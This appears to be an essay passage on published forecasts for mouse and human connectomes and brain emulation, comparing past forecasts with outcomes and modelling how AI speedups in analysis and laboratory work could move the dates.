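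The Transmitter's essay on AI without understanding concludes that taxpayers pay for science mainly because it is useful, and would accept treatments that worked even if nobody understood why. It compares the budget of the main US arts agency, about $200 million a year, with the more than $50 billion that the country's two largest science funders spend. But the essay also argues that short explanations are themselves useful, since people can apply them in new fields. For example, the discovery that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles later inspired the networks that computers use to recognise images.

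People would also need a way to know that the AI was right. Mathematicians can trust a proof too long for anyone to read if a computer has checked each step, but no program can check an explanation of a brain in that way. An AI could prove that its explanation followed from the data, but not that the data covered every situation that mattered. People would have to test samples of its predictions on real brains, and those tests would take as long as any other experiment.

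An AI could make its explanation easier to check by showing its evidence. Yin and Cardona designed their system so that researchers can trace a claim about a fly circuit back to particular cells, connections and published papers. For whole circuits, the model must also propose experiments and state which results would prove it wrong. A person could then check one claim at a time without understanding the entire circuit.

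A shorter version for people might also be possible. Engineers understand the MOS 6502 in terms of registers and adders, and look at its 3,510 transistors only when they need to. Whether this would work for a brain depends on how neatly the brain divides into parts. Newton's laws are short enough to use in explaining to a child why someone on a spinning chair turns faster when they pull in their arms. An essay in The Transmitter raises the question of whether anything so brief could link the features of a large brain model to behaviour.

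We could measure how much a short summary of an AI's explanation leaves out. Suppose the full explanation correctly predicts the results of 90 out of 100 silencing experiments, a ten-page summary predicts 70, and guessing would get 50. The summary then provides half of the full explanation's improvement over guessing, since (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5. If longer summaries kept getting closer to 90, people could eventually learn most of what the AI had found. If even a thousand pages did little better than ten, people could still look up predictions in the full explanation, but they couldn't understand it.

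## Published forecasts and how earlier ones fared

Published forecasts for whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, range from the late 2040s to 2125. Forecasters have mostly given dates for wiring maps and emulations, not functional maps. A functional map needs more than the wiring but probably less than a full emulation, so its date should fall between the two.

### Dates for a wiring map

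Wellcome's 2023 plan allowed up to 17 years for a mouse connectome, or until about 2040 if work began at once. In 2026, Schons thought five years would be enough. The difference comes mostly from new ways to trace neurons, and he assumes that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading. The US National Institutes of Health is more cautious, aiming to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

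The closest thing to an open forecast is a 2021 question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped*. Its 27 forecasters gave a 58 per cent chance that someone would publish a map of that size, about a million terabytes of data, by June 2031. Wellcome expected a whole mouse brain to need half that much data, so the forecast is roughly equivalent to one about mapping a mouse brain. The question does not specify any particular progress in AI.

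Schons estimates, by scaling up from the mouse, that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, but he gives no date for it. His forecast of a human emulation in the late 2040s implies a connectome by then, because he thinks emulation is impossible without a wiring map. He expects the whole emulation to cost only tens of billions of dollars, so the cost of mapping the wiring would have to keep falling.

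### Dates for an emulation

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years, if somebody invests about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay the first human emulation until near the end of the century.

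He bases the fly and zebrafish forecast on dozens of conversations with experts and on technological trends. In May 2026, the Allen Institute gave the same three to eight years and put human emulation a few decades away. The institute was describing the survey of the field that Schons led and an Allen Institute scientist co-wrote, so this is not an independent forecast.

A much larger group gave later dates. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Some had published on how brains store memories, while most had presented work at a computational and systems neuroscience conference. Each gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that an emulation would exist.

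| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These median answers are less precise than they look, because respondents could choose only from 11 listed years and "Never", with no options between 2095 and 2125 or between 2125 and 2150. Someone who had 2115 in mind would have chosen 2125. Only 7 per cent of the conference group and 12 per cent of the memory researchers replied, and about a quarter of those who started did not finish. Some respondents commented that their answers to related questions were wild speculation.

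The neuroscientists also had a stricter target than Schons. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation as a copy of a particular brain whose behaviour would be indistinguishable from the original's. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, without anyone's memories or personality. This difference could easily account for some of the decades between the forecasts.

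The neuroscientists also disagreed about whether a preserved brain contains enough information to copy its long-term memories. The median answer was 40 per cent if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded that brain while it was alive. The date of an emulation depends mainly on scanning dead tissue if the brain's structure is enough, and otherwise on recording living brains, which is much harder to speed up. Schons (2025) wrote in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that robust recording of a whole mouse brain might not come until late this century, if at all. His date for a mouse emulation therefore depends on finding a way to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules.

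Small brains don't necessarily come first either. Schons expects a fly brain within eight years, yet the neuroscientists gave 2045 for a worm with 300 neurons. A crawling worm is hard to record because it swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Researchers have recorded about half of the neurons in worms held still, but fewer than a third in worms free to move.

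Two other forecasts for human brain emulation fall between those of Schons and the neuroscientists. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg built a statistical model of how the necessary technologies might develop. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, the model gives a 50 per cent chance that emulation, if it ever comes, will arrive before 2059. The blog's main criticism was that Sandberg expected computing costs to stop falling soon, by about 2040. In late 2025, the median forecast from 173 forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073.

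| Forecast for a human emulation | Central date | Range | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later if progress is slower | Automatic proofreading, but little help with laboratory work |
| Sandberg, 2014 | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 (middle half of outcomes) | Gradual progress in computing |
| Metaculus, late 2025 | 2073 | 2042 to 2207 | Left to each forecaster |
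| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 (10% to 90%) | Left to each respondent |

One question, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024), does assume highly capable AI, since artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. By November 2025, 76 forecasters had put the chance of uploading within that period at 1 per cent. On a related question, 88 forecasters gave a 65 per cent chance that radical treatments to extend life would be widely available five years after AGI. Like Amodei, the forecasters expected much more from medicine than from uploading. However, AGI need not be superintelligent, and uploading a particular person is harder than building a general model of a human brain.

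### A promised hologram

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that if his Blue Brain Project succeeded, he would send them a hologram of an emulated brain in ten years. The project had begun in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade.

The hologram did not appear in 2019, and nobody has emulated a human brain since. Mineault recounts that the consortium included more than 100 institutions and that its management provoked open letters from neuroscientists. Markram lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly to building software and databases for other researchers. Blue Brain published a model of part of a rat's brain with 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of the target of a whole rat brain, which has roughly 210 million. Reviewers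 of a later paper from the collaboration found the results solid, but thought a much smaller part of the model could probably have produced them.

Mineault blames poor management, but thinks concentrating on computing was a deeper mistake. The simulations needed details about the insides of neurons that nobody had measured, and the project had no plans to measure them. In 2014, the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini had already warned that adding such details to a vast simulation was unlikely to explain what a circuit computes.

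A later simulation supports this diagnosis. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics chips. The model took around ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains, but MRI can't show individual connections. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. By then computers could handle a simulation of the size Markram had promised, but the data to make it resemble a particular brain still did not exist. A superintelligent AI could have quickly written better software for the Human Brain Project, but it would still have lacked that data.

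Other plans from the same period succeeded. In the 2014 book that Mineault revisits, scientists at the Allen Institute proposed to catalogue the mouse brain's cell types, trace its connections and record how neurons respond to images. Anyone can now download the datasets. The institute had a budget, a detailed plan and several hundred people to take the measurements. Brain scientists were much better at forecasting data they planned to collect than at forecasting a simulation that depended on data nobody was collecting.

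### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) had taken a more careful approach by listing the technologies an emulation would need. Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation* quotes its conclusion, which we can compare with what Zanichelli and colleagues found 17 years later.

| What the roadmap called for | Position by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Modest improvements in microscope resolution | Largely achieved, with expansion microscopy as a second route |
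| Harder work on automatic scanning and image processing | Enough for whole fly brains, with proofreading still a problem for mammals |
| A research push to infer what neurons and synapses do | Still unsolved |
| Ordinary progress in brain models and computers | Human-sized simulations run, but slowly and without enough data |

The 2008 roadmap identified the hard parts well. It listed inferring function from structure as a problem that needed a research push, and Zanichelli and colleagues still count it among the main gaps.

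The roadmap's estimate for computers was less accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated in 2008 that $1 million might buy enough computing power by 2019 to emulate a human brain as a network of spiking neurons. Schons estimates that even the simplest simulation of a human brain would now take about 20,000 graphics chips, which would have to cost $50 each to fit within $1 million. The chips also spend most of their time moving data, which an estimate of raw processing power does not account for.

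Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, warned that most forecasts of brain emulation considered only some of the technologies it needs, so they could miss the slowest. Suppose it needs four technologies, each with an 80 per cent chance of being ready by 2050. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four will be ready is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, but a forecaster who considered only computers would put it at 80 per cent.

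### AI forecasts that were too slow

Most AI forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

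The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In November, Alpöge used Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, about 28 years before the median date. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He had also forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

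That survey took place within months of the one where neuroscientists gave 2065 for a mouse brain. Some of Todd's reasons for his own errors also apply to brain mapping, though this doesn't establish that the neuroscientists' date is decades too late as well. He had not fully appreciated that, when progress is exponential, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. By the same reasoning, cutting the cost of mapping a neuron from $1,000 to $100 is as big a step as cutting it from $100 to $10. A billion-dollar mouse connectome may therefore be closer than simply subtracting the dollar amounts would suggest. Mineault also thinks people are very bad at predicting exponential technology.

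But Todd's list consists mainly of software tests and company revenue. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now. The misses are also correlated, because better models raise scores in mathematics and programming together. They are strong evidence that people underestimated how quickly AI would improve at problems whose answers a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about how quickly it could record brain activity in a mouse.

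### Why both records matter

Both records can be informative because brain mapping involves both software and physical work. Neuron-tracing software has improved quickly, like Todd's examples. Schons thinks programs such as Google's PATHFINDER may substantially reduce the billions of dollars that Wellcome expected proofreading to cost, though proofreading is still a bottleneck for mammals. Physical work has more often run late. Janelia, for instance, expected to finish its connectome of a whole fly nervous system by 2022 and released it in 2025.

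Neither record establishes what a superintelligent AI could do in a laboratory. The Human Brain Project failed partly because of bad management, which such an AI might avoid, and no AI of the period could direct experiments. Pessimists about measurement have also been wrong, as Crick was when he called it impossible to map a cubic millimetre of brain. Still, someone who uses Todd's results to move a forecast to an earlier date should say which steps will speed up. Schons does this when he explains why his dates are not earlier. He expects extraordinary acceleration in some places, but not in the steps whose length depends on chemistry and physics.

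### How the assumption changes the date

We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose a forecast leaves T years of work. A share a is analysis, which AI makes s times faster, and a share b is laboratory work that it makes r times faster. The remaining share c keeps its old pace. The work then takes

T × (a/s + b/r + c) years.

Nobody has measured how the work of producing an emulation divides between analysis and laboratory work, so this example assumes the same split as in the ten-month mouse study, 40 per cent analysis and 60 per cent laboratory work. It also assumes that AI does the analysis 100 times faster. If the laboratory work doesn't speed up, the project takes 60.4 per cent of the original time (0.4 + 60). If AI also makes all the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls to 6.4 per cent. If AI can speed up only half of the laboratory work tenfold, because the other half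 is growth, healing and learning, the total is 33.4 per cent.

The table applies these figures to three forecasts for a human brain emulation, assuming the AI arrives at the start of 2027. Schons's forecast is the late 2040s, which the table treats as 2048.

| Original forecast | Only analysis is faster | Half the laboratory work is faster too | All the laboratory work is faster too |
|---|---|---|---|
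| 2048 (Schons) | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| 2073 (Metaculus) | 2055 | 2042 | 2030 |
| 2125 (Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues) | 2086 | 2060 | 2033 |

The forecasts remain 46 years apart if AI speeds up only the analysis, but five years apart if it speeds up everything. In the first case, the date still depends heavily on which original forecast was right. The estimate that emulation would take about a year after superintelligence belongs with the last column, because its author expects AI to automate the physical work too. Amodei's tenfold rate would move the neuroscientists' forecast from 2125 to about 2037, although he does not expect uploading within the five to ten years he considers.

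These dates are probably too early even if the shares are right. Some forecasters had already allowed for better AI, so applying the speedup to their dates counts part of AI's effect twice. The speedup also can't start until the AI exists. If the AI arrived in 2035 and sped up only the analysis, Schons's date of 2048 would move to 2043 instead of 2040.

The same choice of assumption matters less for a mouse connectome, because more microscopes could shorten the imaging without any new discovery. A functional map is harder to speed up because it needs rounds of experiments on living animals.
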